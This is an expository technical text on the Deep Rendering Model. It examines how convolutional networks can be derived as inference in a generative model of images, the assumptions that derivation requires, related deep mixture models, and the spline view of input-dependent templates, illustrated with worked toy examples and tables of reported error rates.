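The model needs even more sharing than the example of 62 matrices suggests. Under the 2016 definition, each unit has four possible shifts and can be on or off, so it has eight states. A level with 100 units has 8¹⁰⁰ settings, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to store a matrix for each. The split into TZΓM solves this because all settings share the same filters and differ only in their switches and shifts. The two convolutional layers in the Stanford example, run in reverse as renderers, would have 450 and 1,500 weights, not counting the constants, however many settings there are.

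The drawback of the deep model is that it can't produce arbitrary templates. It works well only if real nuisances combine roughly as the matrices do, and some don't. Patel and colleagues list occlusion, where one object hides another, among the things that such a chain captures badly. In the four-pixel example, turning on a bar and a dot in the left half gives (2, 1), as if the two were transparent and their brightness added up. An opaque bar in front of the dot would give (1, 1).

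### Related models that multiply layers

Other researchers had built chains like this before 2015. They started with the factor analyser, a statistical model that generates an observation by multiplying a short list of random numbers by a matrix and adding constants and noise. A mixture of factor analysers has several such matrices and picks one at random for each observation.

Tang, Salakhutdinov and Hinton (2012), in *Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers*, stacked these mixtures, so that a second mixture supplies the list of numbers that goes into the first. They showed that multiplying the two layers' matrices gives a one-layer model with exactly the same distribution, which let them test whether keeping the matrices separate helps. They trained a one-layer mixture with 20 components on 24 × 24 images of faces, then gave each component a second layer with five components of its own. They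 continued training this model in two forms, one with separate layers and one with the layers multiplied together.

At that point the two versions described the same distribution, but the multiplied version had more freedom to change because, by their formulas, its matrices have about 16.6 million weights, compared with 4.8 million for the separate layers. The multiplied version soon began to overfit. It kept improving on the training faces while getting worse on others, whereas the version with separate layers improved on both. This is good evidence that sharing factors helps a model learn, although the experiment tested a model of faces without class labels, not a classifier.

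In the model of Tang and colleagues, each second-layer matrix combines with only one first-layer matrix. *Factoring Variations in Natural Images with Deep Gaussian Mixture Models*, by van den Oord and Schrauwen, describes a deep Gaussian mixture in which any matrix in one layer can combine with any matrix in the next. Three layers with 3, 2 and 3 matrices therefore give 18 products from 8 matrices. On 8 × 8 patches of photographs, models with two or three layers seemed to generalise better than models with one.

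Statisticians still use and extend this family, mainly to sort data into clusters. The formulas in Wu and McLachlan's review *Deep Mixture Models* (2026) show how it differs from the Deep Rendering Model. In a deep Gaussian mixture, the list at the top is random and averages zero, so the product of all the matrices determines how observations spread around their average, and the constants added at each layer determine the average. In the Deep Rendering Model, the list at the top is the fixed template μ(c), so the full product gives the average picture.

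The rendering model is also random only in the choice of class and nuisances and in the pixel noise. The model of Tang and colleagues and the deep Gaussian mixtures that Wu and McLachlan review add noise at every layer. In van den Oord and Schrauwen's version, only the list at the top and the choice of matrices are random. Unlike the others, the rendering model has switches, stacks of feature maps and local connections, which Patel and colleagues need to derive a convolutional network.

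### Different layers with the same product

A product doesn't determine its factors. For example, 12 is both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6. With matrices, we can replace Λ₁ with Λ₁R and Λ₂ with R⁻¹Λ₂, where R is any invertible matrix of the right size, and the product stays the same because R and R⁻¹ cancel. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives this as the basic symmetry of a linear network, which has no ReLUs or other operations between its layers.

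To see this in the four-pixel example, leave all the switches on and replace the dot with "bar plus dot", which is (2, 1). In each half of the image, R has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and its inverse has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). The layers then look like this:

| First-layer unit | What it draws | Weight for class A | Weight for class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar, left | 1 1 0 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Bar plus dot, left | 2 1 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
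| Bar, right | 0 0 1 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Bar plus dot, right | 0 0 2 1 | 1 | 0 |

Class A is now (1, 1, 0, 0) − (0, 0, 1, 1) + (0, 0, 2, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 0), and class B is −(1, 1, 0, 0) + (2, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 1) = (1, 0, 1, 1). Both pictures are the same as before, although both layers have changed. The dot has disappeared from the filters, and class A now has a negative weight for a bar on the right, where it never had a bar. In a purely linear network, then, the filters of one layer are partly arbitrary, and a pattern in them may be an accident of training.

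Switches remove most of this freedom. If we turn off "bar plus dot" on the right, the rewritten model produces (1, 1, −1, −1) for class A, which the original model never produces. Because each unit can be turned off separately, R must not mix units, and can only reorder them and multiply each one by a nonzero number.

In the version of the model they use in 2016, Patel and colleagues also require the lists at the intermediate levels to contain no negative numbers. This rules out the negative weights in the table, but it would not be enough without the switches. We could replace the dot with "dot minus bar", which is (0, −1), and give the four units weights of 1, 0, 1 and 1 for class A and 1, 1, 1 and 0 for class B. None of these weights is negative, and the pictures are the same as before.

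A ReLU has a similar effect in a network. Suppose two units have the values 3 and −2. Adding them and then applying the ReLU gives 1, but applying the ReLU to each and then adding gives 3, so a matrix that mixes units can't be moved from one side of the ReLU to the other. Reordering the units, or rescaling one by a positive number as in the earlier example of doubling and halving, doesn't change the network's output if the next layer compensates. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) treats networks that differ only in these two ways as equivalent.

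Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, proved that the only invertible matrices that give the same result whether applied before or after a ReLU are those that reorder units and rescale them by positive numbers. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, they also applied a matrix to the channels of one layer just before the ReLU, froze the network up to that layer and retrained the rest. The network recovered much more of its accuracy when the matrix only reordered and rescaled the channels than when it was a random rotation, which mixes them.

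The result suggests that individual units in a ReLU network are less arbitrary than the linear argument implies. Godfrey and colleagues found that rotating a layer's output in a ResNet-50 reduced the number of interpretable units. Rotation did not have this effect in a ResNet-50 without the ReLU at that point, or in a ConvNeXt, which has no ReLU there. They cautiously suggest that this may justify the common practice of studying single units, but only in layers followed by a suitable nonlinearity.

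Where two linear layers follow each other directly, as in Gavrikov and Keuper's networks with added pointwise layers, we can still insert R freely.

With 256 units between two linear layers, R has 65,536 entries that we can vary. With a ReLU between the layers, we can instead vary 256 scaling factors and the order of the units. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved that every fully connected ReLU architecture with at least two units in the input layer and in each hidden layer has a region of weight settings where the network's function determines all the weights, apart from reordering and positive rescaling. But they also constructed regions where the weights can vary in further ways without changing the function, even though no unit is superfluous. The theorem doesn't establish which kind of region training reaches.

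So for ReLU networks, inserting R only weakly supports the claim that inspecting single layers is fruitless. The exchange of bars and dots is a better argument because it doesn't depend on the network being linear. It shows that one also has to look at the layer below, but it doesn't show that one has to multiply out the whole network.

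## How does the rendering model turn into a convolutional network, and what must be assumed?

The rendering model goes from a class to an image. To recognise an object, we have to go the other way and find the class, switches and shifts that most probably produced the image. Patel and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this search consists of convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling, in the same order as in a convolutional network.

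### From probabilities to inner products

In this model, an explanation of an image is a class c together with a setting g of all the nuisances, including the switches. The conventional way to classify an image is to add up the probabilities of each class's explanations and choose the class with the highest total. Patel and colleagues instead use max-sum inference, which finds the single most probable explanation and takes its class as the answer.

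Because the noise is Gaussian, an explanation becomes less probable as the squared distance between its template μ(c, g) and the image I grows. If all explanations start out equally likely, the best one has the largest value of −½‖I − μ(c, g)‖², where ‖·‖² is the squared norm, the sum of the squared entries. Multiplying this out gives

⟨μ(c, g), I⟩ − ½‖μ(c, g)‖² − ½‖I‖²

where the angle brackets denote an inner product. The last term is the same for every explanation, so it can't affect the choice. If all templates have the same norm, the middle term doesn't affect it either. What remains is template matching: we look for the class and nuisances whose template has the largest inner product with the image.

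### Moving the maximum inside the product

In the deep model, the template is the product Λ₁ ⋯ Λ_L μ(c), so its inner product with the image is

μ(c)ᵀ Λ_Lᵀ ⋯ Λ₁ᵀ I

The raised T marks the transpose of a matrix, which swaps its rows and columns. Read from right to left, the expression starts with the image and ends with a score for class c. We need the largest score over every combination of nuisance settings, but there are far too many combinations to try them all.

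Let a be the contribution of the higher levels, and let b and c be the values of two options at the lowest level. If a is positive, the larger of ab and ac is a times the larger of b and c, so we can choose between b and c before we know a. We can therefore choose the lowest level's nuisances first, separately for each unit, and pass only the largest values upwards. We repeat this at each higher level until only the class is left to choose.

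Each ingredient of the rendering matrices becomes a familiar operation:

- To draw a part, a unit multiplies its filter by a number and adds the result to a patch of the image. The transposed operation takes the inner product of the same filter with the patch. If all positions share one filter, this is a convolution.
- A unit whose inner product is u contributes u if its switch is on and 0 if it is off. The better option is the larger of u and 0, which is the ReLU.
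- A unit may have drawn its part at any of four positions. The best one is where the inner product is largest, so the network keeps the maximum of the four, which is max-pooling.

The network's final linear layer takes the inner product of the last feature maps with the abstract template μ(c) of each class.

The four-pixel example shows that this gives the right answer. For the image (1, 1, 1, 0), the calculation is as follows:

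| First-layer unit | Inner product with the image | Contribution to class A | Contribution to class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar, left | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Dot, left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bar, right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dot, right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | | 3 | 2 |

The full templates give the same scores. The inner product of the image with class A's (1, 1, 1, 0) is 3, and with class B's (1, 0, 1, 1) it is 2.

The ReLU made no difference here because no inner product was negative. If the third pixel is instead −1, meaning darker than average, the right dot's inner product is −1, the ReLU replaces it with 0, and class A scores 2. We can check this by comparing the new image, (1, 1, −1, 0), with class A's four pictures. The inner products are 1 with both parts on, 2 with only the bar, −1 with only the dot and 0 with neither. The network computes the highest of these four scores without rendering any of the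 pictures. With 100 switches, it would apply a ReLU to each switch separately instead of comparing the image with 2¹⁰⁰ pictures.

Pooling matters when the dot can sit on either pixel of its half. In the image (1, 1, 0, 1), for example, class A's dot has moved one pixel to the right. Without pooling, both classes score 2. With pooling, the value for class A's dot is the larger of 0 and 1, so class A scores 3 and class B still scores 2.

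### Almost no noise

Choosing the single most probable explanation of an image can give a different answer from adding up the probabilities of all the explanations for each object. Suppose an image has one explanation as a horse, with probability 0.3, and three as a deer, with probability 0.2 each. Max-sum inference chooses the horse, although the image is twice as likely to show a deer.

The two methods agree when one explanation outweighs all the others together, which happens as the noise approaches zero. Patel and colleagues take this limit in their proofs. This assumption suits an image with one clear explanation better than it suits a blurred photograph.

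The limit also removes the model's prior probabilities. In the one-layer model, a part that is drawn in one in ten image patches gets a bias of ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, so its unit responds only to fairly strong evidence. The deep proof has no such term because, without noise, even the smallest difference in distance outweighs any prior. Patel and colleagues link the ReLU's many zeros to switches that are rarely on, but their theorem about deep networks doesn't use that rarity.

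### Equal norms and zero biases

Patel and colleagues drop the middle term, ½‖μ(c, g)‖², by assuming that every template has the same norm, whatever the class and nuisances. This can't be true of a model with switches. In the example, class A's template has a squared norm of 3 with both parts on, 2 with only the bar on and 0 with neither.

Dropping the term can make the network choose the wrong class. Take the image (1, 0.1, 0, 0), which is nearly a single dot on the left. Class B can produce that dot, at a squared distance of only 0.01 from the image. Class A's closest picture is the left bar, at a squared distance of 0.81. But the network gives class A a score of 1.1 and class B a score of 1, because the bar's filter covers both pixels and adds the extra 0.1.

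In this example, biases would solve the problem. A unit should switch on only if its inner product exceeds half the squared norm of the part it draws. This threshold is 1 for a bar and ½ for a dot, so the biases are −1 and −½, and with them class A scores 0.1 and class B scores 0.5. But Patel and colleagues also set the constants that the renderer adds at each layer to zero, and their deep network has no biases. In a larger model, fixed biases would help less, because the norm also depends on how strongly the higher levels drive each part and on how the parts overlap.

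### No negative numbers between the layers

The rule about ab and ac fails when a is negative, because the smaller of b and c then gives the larger product. Patel and colleagues therefore don't allow negative numbers in the intermediate templates, the lists passed between levels of the renderer.

We can see why by adding a class C to the example, with a bar on the left and a weight of −1 on the right dot. Its picture is (1, 1, −1, 0). If the image is exactly this picture, the dot's inner product is −1. Multiplying it by the weight of −1 gives +1, so the switch should be on and the score should be 3. The correct switch setting depends on the sign of a weight in the layer above, but the ReLU replaces the −1 with 0 before that weight is applied, so the network's score is only 2.

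Without the restriction, the derivation leads to what Patel and colleagues call a signed network (their Theorem B.8). This network reverses the sign of a unit's response before the ReLU wherever the template from above is negative, and reverses it back afterwards. The class and the higher nuisances haven't been inferred yet on the way up, so the network has to compute a result for every possible pattern of signs, and a layer of 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰ patterns. Ordinary convolutional networks don't work this way, so the derivation matches them only under the restriction.

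If the restriction has to hold for every setting of the switches, no filter above the first layer can contain a negative weight, because turning off all units but one leaves only that unit's filter. The abstract class templates can't contain negative numbers either, but ordinary trained networks have negative weights in every layer.

### Switches that ignore one another

The theorem also assumes that the switches are independent. If overlapping parts could not be switched on together, the network would have to choose the best part in each neighbourhood instead of applying a ReLU to each unit separately.

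The simplification causes no error in the example, because neither class uses two parts in the same half. But suppose a class has a weight of 1 on both left-hand units. For the image (1, 1, 0, 0), the network adds 2 for the bar and 1 for the dot, counting the first pixel twice. If only one part could be present, the score would be 2.

### Transposes and pseudoinverses

Patel and colleagues had derived the network slightly differently in 2015. They added noise at every level of the renderer, which makes the errors in neighbouring pixels depend on one another, so they had to remove these dependencies before matching. As a result, the network's filters were pseudoinverses of the rendering matrices (matrices that undo them as far as possible) instead of transposes.

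This affects the storage claim, which comes from the same 2015 paper. The product of the network's weights is the template itself when the network uses transposes, but generally not when it uses pseudoinverses. If all switches in the four-pixel example are on, the pseudoinverse network's weights multiply out to (0, 1, 1, −1) for class A and (1, −1, 0, 1) for class B. This network separates the classes well, with scores of 2 and 0 for class A's picture, but its multiplied weights don't look like that picture.

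So even within the model, multiplying a network's weights gives an image of the class only under the 2016 derivation. The draft by Patel and colleagues had inverse matrices where the published version has transposes. The reviewers may have contributed to this change, since one of them couldn't see where the inverses came from.

### Letting the weights go free

Even if all these assumptions held, the resulting network's weights would have to take a specific form. In the one-layer model with noise variance σ², the weights for a template μ must be μ/σ² and the bias must be −‖μ‖²/(2σ²), plus any terms for the priors. Engineers don't impose these constraints when they train a convolutional network. To address this difference, Patel and colleagues use a procedure they call discriminative relaxation.

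They start with a model that we could train to make both the images and their labels as probable as possible. By the rules of probability, this objective has two parts: how probable the label is given the image, and how probable the image is by itself. The relaxation has three steps:

1. Give each part its own copy of the parameters and require the two copies to be equal.
2. Drop this requirement. The part about images no longer affects the classifier, so drop it too.
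3. Rewrite the remaining parameters as weights and biases, and drop the rules that connect them to templates.

That leaves the ordinary way to train a classifier. Patel and colleagues describe this as separating the world, which generates the images, from the brain, which labels them.

After the relaxation, the weights no longer have to be templates. Classes A and B both have bright first and third pixels. If we subtract (1, 0, 1, 0) from both templates, class A's weights become (0, 1, 0, 0) and class B's become (0, 0, 0, 1). Both scores fall by the same amount on every image, so the difference between them is unchanged and both sets of weights fit any labels equally well. But class A's new weights are nonzero at only one pixel, although its picture has three bright pixels.

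The layered network can do the same without changing its filters if class A puts a weight of 1 on the left bar and −1 on the left dot, and class B puts the same weights on the right bar and dot. Some of these weights are negative, so unconstrained training can also break the rule about signs.

The derivation shows that a network with the right weights would carry out inference in the rendering model, but it gives no reason to expect training to find those weights, or even similar ones. This is the main gap in the argument for factorised storage, which is a claim about trained networks. In a footnote to the 2015 paper, Patel and colleagues add that the relaxation is "a many-to-one mapping", in which several generative models can lead to the same classifier. So even if a network's operations matched the model's inference perfectly, that would not show that the network had learned this model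 rather than another.

They justify the relaxation by arguing that, with enough labels, free weights let the network compensate when real images violate the model's assumptions. But this compensation moves the weights away from the model's templates, which makes the problem worse.

In the 2015 version, the classes at the top of the rendering model also generally differ from the dataset's labels. Patel and colleagues add one more linear layer, outside the model, to convert the classes into labels. On this account, the template of "horse" is in a combination of the model's classes rather than in the model itself.

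### What the reviewers objected to

The conference published five reviews of the draft by Patel and colleagues. The reviewers generally liked the idea, and one called the derivation probably the strongest part of the paper. They criticized its assumptions, its match with real networks and its experiments.

The reviewer who doubted the claim about finer and finer detail also questioned the zero-noise limit, and wrote that whether it holds "makes ALL the difference in practice". A second reviewer complained that some quite restrictive assumptions appeared only in the supplement. A third, the only one to claim expert knowledge, asked whether the probabilities of the nuisances play any part in inference, "as they should".

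The sceptical reviewer also pointed out that the derived network differs from well-known ones. AlexNet normalises its feature maps differently, VGG has several convolutions in a row before each pooling step, and GoogLeNet splits into parallel branches and joins them again. VGG's difference is minor, since a convolution without pooling is a layer whose parts can't shift, but GoogLeNet's parallel branches need a different renderer.

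The experiments in the draft covered only the one-layer model, and only on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Several reviewers found this too limited. The expert asked whether the model could learn from real photographs of an ImageNet category and generate realistic images.

Patel and colleagues added deeper models and tests on CIFAR-10 for the final version, but they still had no results on ImageNet, no realistic images and no test of whether each layer adds finer detail.

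### How well the model classifies

The table shows error rates from the final version by Patel and colleagues. When only some training images had labels, the model also learned from the unlabeled ones by reconstructing them.

| Dataset and model | Labelled images | Rendering model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 layer | 60,000 | 1.21% | 1.30% (matching convolutional network) |
| MNIST, 5 layers | 60,000 | 0.89% | 0.81% (matching convolutional network) |
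| MNIST, 5 layers | 100 | 3.50% | 0.93% (Improved GAN) |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 4,000 | 23.24% | 18.63% (Improved GAN) |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 50,000 | 11.37% | 9.27% (Conv-Large, a similar convolutional network) |

With all labels available, the deep rendering models did slightly worse than ordinary networks of the same shape. On MNIST, the difference was only 8 of the 10,000 test images. The one-layer model learned faster, reaching an error of 1.5% after 18 passes through the training data, while the ordinary network needed 40. The expert reviewer warned that counting passes can mislead if each one takes longer.

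The model was most useful when labels were scarce. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with the Deep Rendering Mixture Model*, added two penalties to the training objective. One discourages negative numbers in the intermediate templates, and the other keeps the predicted classes close to their expected frequencies. With 100 labels on MNIST, the error was 13.41% with neither penalty, 12.28% with only the penalty on negative numbers, 1.36% with only the penalty on class frequencies, and 0.57% with both, which was the best result at the time. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the error was 21.8%, higher than Improved GAN's 18.63%.

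These figures show that the rendering model can be the basis of a good classifier, and that training a network to reconstruct images helps when there are few labels. They don't test the storage claim, because a network can classify digits with an error of 0.89% whether or not the product of its weights looks like a digit. Nguyen and colleagues also had to add the penalty on negative numbers, so its success doesn't suggest that ordinary training produces non-negative templates.

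Another experiment tested more directly what the layers contain. In 2015, Patel and colleagues trained a five-layer network to classify computer-generated images of objects such as planes, whose exact position and orientation they knew. They then tested how well a linear classifier could recover the object's identity, position and orientation from each layer. Identity became easier to recover with each layer, while information about nuisances such as tilt and position first rose and then fell.

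This fits the idea that a network first works out the nuisances and then discards them. But many accounts of deep networks would predict the same result, and the experiment measured the layers' responses to images, not their weights.

### A model with connected switches

In *A Bayesian Perspective of Convolutional Neural Networks through a Deconvolutional Generative Model* (2019), Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, including Patel and Baraniuk, tried to fix some of these faults. They criticise the earlier model for treating all nuisances as independent, which they call "rather unrealistic", and blame this assumption for the missing biases.

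Their Deconvolutional Generative Model also renders images with a product of matrices, but its switches and shifts depend on one another across layers. In a face, for example, the position of the head limits where the eyes can be, and if there is no face, there are probably no eyes. To express this, the model gives every combination of switches and shifts a score and makes combinations with higher scores more probable. A unit adds bh to the score if its switch is on and nothing if it is off, where h is the number the unit receives from the level above and b is a learned constant.

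Suppose a unit's filter has inner product u with the patch below. Turning the unit on adds hu for the match with the image and hb from the prior, for a total of h(u + b). If h isn't negative, the unit should be on whenever u + b is positive, which gives ReLU(u + b). The constant b is the bias of an ordinary network.

The prior can now supply the biases of −1 and −½ that corrected the scores in the four-pixel example. These biases don't come from the templates' norms, which Nguyen and colleagues still treat as constant in their main theorems. In an appendix, they extend one of the results to norms that vary within limits.

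Nguyen and colleagues mostly keep the other assumptions. They still take the noise to zero and list the case of larger noise as an open problem. Their theorem makes the role of non-negative templates more precise. The network's score is never higher than that of the best explanation, and the two are guaranteed to be equal only if no intermediate image contains negative numbers. They differ in the example of class C, where the network's score was 2 instead of 3. Nguyen and colleagues use discriminative relaxation too, so the main gap remains.

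Nguyen and colleagues partly answer the reviewers' point about architectures by adding connections that skip levels of the renderer, which lets them derive two later designs, ResNet and DenseNet. They also show the images that a trained five-layer model produces at each level for MNIST digits. The upper levels contain only coarse shapes, the digit starts to emerge at the second level from the bottom, and it is clearer at the lowest. This supports the coarse-to-fine reading, but they had trained the model to reconstruct digits, so the images don't show that an ordinary classifier contains the same information.

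On CIFAR-10, the new model was consistently more accurate than the old one:

| Model | Error with 4,000 labels | Error with 50,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained only on labelled images | 20.66% | 5.82% |
| Deep Rendering Model | 15.36% | 5.75% |
| Deconvolutional Generative Model | 14.41% | 5.57% |
| The same with a penalty on improbable switches and shifts | 14.18% | 5.35% |

Connecting the switches and shifts helped, though not by much. With 4,000 labels, the best competing method had an error of 10.55%.

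Nguyen and colleagues warn that their model "may not generate good looking images", because they didn't train it for that purpose. That choice is reasonable for a classifier but awkward for the storage claim. If a model built as a renderer and partly trained to reconstruct images may still draw them poorly, we have even less reason to expect good pictures from the weights of a network trained only on labels.

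### Newer theories of networks as message passing

Max-sum inference is a form of message passing, in which each part of a model sends a summary of its results to its neighbours. In the rendering model, the feature maps are the messages. Several researchers have recently returned to this idea, using hierarchies of symbols instead of matrices.

Mei (2025), in *U-Nets as Belief Propagation*, studied a tree-shaped model with the label at the root and the pixels at the ends of the branches. Each node takes one of a fixed number of values, drawn at random with probabilities that depend on its parent's value. To classify an image by belief propagation, each node sends its parent a list showing how well each possible value of the parent would explain the pixels below. Belief propagation adds up the probabilities of all hidden values instead of keeping only the best, so it doesn't need the zero-noise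 limit and would choose the deer in the earlier example.

Mei proved that a type of convolutional network can approximate this calculation, and that the number of training images it needs grows only polynomially with the number of pixels. In a simple case with two values per node, the number of images grows at most as the fourth power, ignoring smaller factors. For the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image, the fourth power is about 90 trillion, so the result is useful for its growth rate but doesn't give a practical estimate of how many images are needed.

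The match with real networks is again loose. Mei acknowledges that the theory's "convolutions" process each position separately, whereas the usual ones match a filter with a patch. The proof also assumes that a node's children are independent once the parent's value is known, much like the independent switches. It covers the network with the lowest possible training error but doesn't show that ordinary training finds that network.

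The rendering model also uses ReLUs differently from Mei's network. Each one determines whether a part is present, whereas groups of ReLUs in Mei's network only approximate a smooth function, so a single unit needn't represent anything.

Mei also covers U-Nets, which process an image up to a coarse summary and then back down to full size. They can remove noise from an image by passing messages in both directions. In 2015, Patel and colleagues suggested that ordinary convolutional networks do poorly with clutter and hidden objects because they pass messages only upwards.

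Two papers from 2026 deal with training. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* studies a model where each symbol expands into a short string of lower-level symbols, according to one of m rules. With eight rules, two symbols per string and three levels, each class has 8⁷, or about 2 million, variants. The paper proves that a convolutional network can learn to classify them from a number of examples that grows roughly like m to the power of the number of levels. In this case that is 8³ = 512, before other factors. But the network has to know the string length in advance.

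*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) contains a similar proof for residual networks, in which each layer's output is added to its input. Here, the network and the training method can be designed without knowing the hierarchy. Both proofs assume that the layers are trained one at a time, whereas engineers usually train them all together.

These results make it more plausible that deep networks can learn to reverse a hierarchical process. They don't support the claim about multiplying weights, because a class in these models is a set of rules for replacing symbols, and multiplying matrices cannot turn those rules into a picture. If anything, the 2026 proof about random hierarchies suggests that networks store what they learn differently, because they learn the hierarchy one level at a time. A single layer could therefore contain all the rules for its own level, in terms of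 the symbols that the layer below detects.

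## What does the product of a trained network's weights look like?

Patel and colleagues propose multiplying the weights of all of a network's layers to see what the network has stored. But in a trained network, ReLUs and max-pooling come between the layers, and their effect depends on the image.

The two-pixel edge detector from earlier therefore has two products, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and each is correct for half of all images.

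### One product for each region

For a given image, each ReLU in effect multiplies its input by 1 or 0, and max-pooling multiplies the largest number in each square by 1 and the others by 0. Once we know these 1s and 0s, we can write them as matrices and include them in the product.

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, used this to write a network's class scores for an image x as A[x]x + b[x]. (Baraniuk is also one of the authors of the Deep Rendering Model.) For a network with two convolutional layers and a final linear layer,

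A[x] = W P₂D₂C₂ P₁D₁C₁

- C₁ and C₂ are the two convolutions, written as matrices.
- D₁ and D₂ hold the ReLU choices for this image.
- P₁ and P₂ hold the pooling choices for this image.
- W is the final linear layer.

The other term, b[x], collects the biases. Each layer's bias passes through the layers above it, so b[x] also depends on the image.

A[x] has one row per class, and each row has as many entries as the image. The rows are therefore templates in the same sense as in a one-layer classifier, but they can change from image to image, so we can call them input-dependent templates.

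Images that lead to the same choices at every ReLU and pooling step share the same templates. These images form a region within which the whole network is a linear classifier. Mathematicians call a function made of such pieces a spline, so this account is known as the spline theory of deep networks. A layer with 100 ReLUs has 2¹⁰⁰ possible on/off patterns, although many may never occur.

An input-dependent template is also the gradient of the class score. A small enough change to one pixel doesn't flip any ReLU, so the score changes by the size of the change times the template's value at that pixel. Software for training networks already computes gradients by working backwards through the layers (backpropagation), and one such pass gives the template without writing out any of the matrices. The score minus the template's inner product with the image is then b[x].

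We can check this with the four-pixel network of bars and dots. For the image (1, 1, 1, 0), all four first-layer units are on, and the product for class A is (1, 1, 1, 0), class A's picture. For (1, 1, −1, 0), both units on the right are off, and the product is (1, 1, 0, 0), class A's picture without the dot. The recipe works perfectly here because we took the network's weights from the renderer.

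Balestriero and Baraniuk had already described networks as template-matching machines in *Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Their 2018 paper also extends a result about the rendering model to a wider class of networks: matching layer by layer finds the best template overall if no layer after the first has negative weights.

### Residual networks have many products

In a residual network, a block of layers adds its output to its input. Let P₁ and P₂ be the matrices of two such blocks for one image, and let I be the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. In the simplest case, the two blocks together compute

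(I + P₂)(I + P₁) = I + P₁ + P₂ + P₂P₁

This is a sum of four products. One skips both blocks, two pass through one block each, and one passes through both. Balestriero and Baraniuk describe a residual network as a collection of networks of different depths that share weights.

With 16 blocks, as in ResNet-50, there are 65,536 products. Only one contains every block, and about four in five contain between six and ten. The template in this type of network is therefore a sum that includes many shorter products, not just the product of all the layers. These counts don't measure how much each product contributes to the template.

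According to Balestriero and Baraniuk, experiments on plain networks have found that the product approaches zero as the number of layers grows. The direct connections prevent this by adding the shorter products.

### What the templates look like

Balestriero and Baraniuk trained a convolutional network and a small residual network and displayed some of the networks' templates. They showed the templates for plane, ship and dog for a CIFAR-10 photograph of an airplane, and the templates for 8, 6 and 3 for an MNIST image of an 8.

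They found it intriguing that the templates resemble an airplane or an 8, or an "anti-airplane" or "anti-8", but conceded that they "might seem rather incoherent on visual inspection". They still considered the templates tuned to the image, because the correct class's template has a high inner product with that image.

This is much weaker than Patel and colleagues' claim that the product gives meaningful images of objects. The input image determines which units are on, so a template that looks like an airplane might simply reproduce the airplane in the photograph.

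Balestriero and Baraniuk prove that this happens in an idealised case. They assume that the network is flexible enough to have any templates it needs for each training image, that the training images have equal length, that the total size of the templates is limited, and that training reaches the best possible result. The correct class's template is then a positive multiple of the training image, and every other class's template is a negative multiple of it. With ten classes, the template for each incorrect class is one ninth as large as the template for the correct one.

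The most efficient way to raise a template's inner product with an image is to point the template in the same direction as the image, and the most efficient way to lower it is to point the template in the opposite direction. So in this ideal network, the "dog" template for a photograph of an airplane is a faint negative of that airplane and contains nothing that looks like a dog.

Real networks are less extreme, but Balestriero and Baraniuk found that on MNIST, the templates of wrong classes pointed more nearly opposite to the correct class's template in a large network than in a small one.

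In the rendering model, by contrast, the dog template should always be a picture of a dog, in whichever pose best matches the image. A better test of stored appearance would therefore be to compute the dog template for photographs of airplanes, ships and horses and see whether it looks like a dog each time. The "anti-airplane" templates suggest that it would not always look like one.

The templates produced by multiplying a network's weights together can look incoherent because discriminative relaxation lets a template separate the classes without looking like its own class. This incoherence isn't inevitable. Researchers have found clearer structure in the gradients of adversarially robust networks, and others have designed networks whose weights multiply into readable templates.

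### How much the biases decide

A[x] alone also leaves out b[x]. Balestriero and Baraniuk tested how much the omission matters by training the same convolutional network in four ways, with or without biases and with or without batch normalisation, which recentres and rescales the numbers inside a network and usually makes training faster. They then classified test images twice, once with the full scores and once with the templates alone.

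| Trained with | MNIST, full scores | MNIST, templates alone | CIFAR-10, full scores | CIFAR-10, templates alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 99.4% | 99.4% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Biases | 99.4% | 99.4% | 78.5% | 66.5% |
| Batch normalisation | 67.9% | 67.9% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Both | 99.5% | 81.9% | 80.6% | 34.6% |

The network without biases or batch normalisation did well, so templates can contain nearly everything a classifier needs. The network with both, which is closest to ordinary practice, was the most accurate of the four, but its templates alone classified only 34.6% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In such a network, even a perfect display of A[x] would miss much of what determines the answer.

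The split between templates and biases, and therefore the 34.6%, depends partly on which pixel values count as zero. If we subtract an average image m from every input and adjust the network to compensate, the templates stay the same, but A[x]m moves into the bias term. The missing part is still a problem for the recipe, because b[x] is a single number per class and can't be displayed as a picture.

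### Changing the rule at each ReLU

Researchers were already looking at these templates as "saliency maps". *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* displayed the gradient of a class score for a given image as a picture of the pixels that affect the score most. Balestriero and Baraniuk point out that in a network made of linear pieces, this gradient is the exact template for that image. In other networks, it only approximates how the score behaves near that image.

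Saliency maps tend to be noisy, so researchers looked for cleaner pictures. Zeiler and Fergus introduced the deconvolutional network, and Springenberg and colleagues guided backpropagation. Both methods send a signal backwards through the network's weights, as the gradient does, but treat each ReLU differently.

The gradient passes the signal back only through units that were on for the image. Deconvolution ignores whether a unit was on and passes the signal back if it is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both. The table shows what each method passes back through a single ReLU:

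| Input to the ReLU | Signal from above | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

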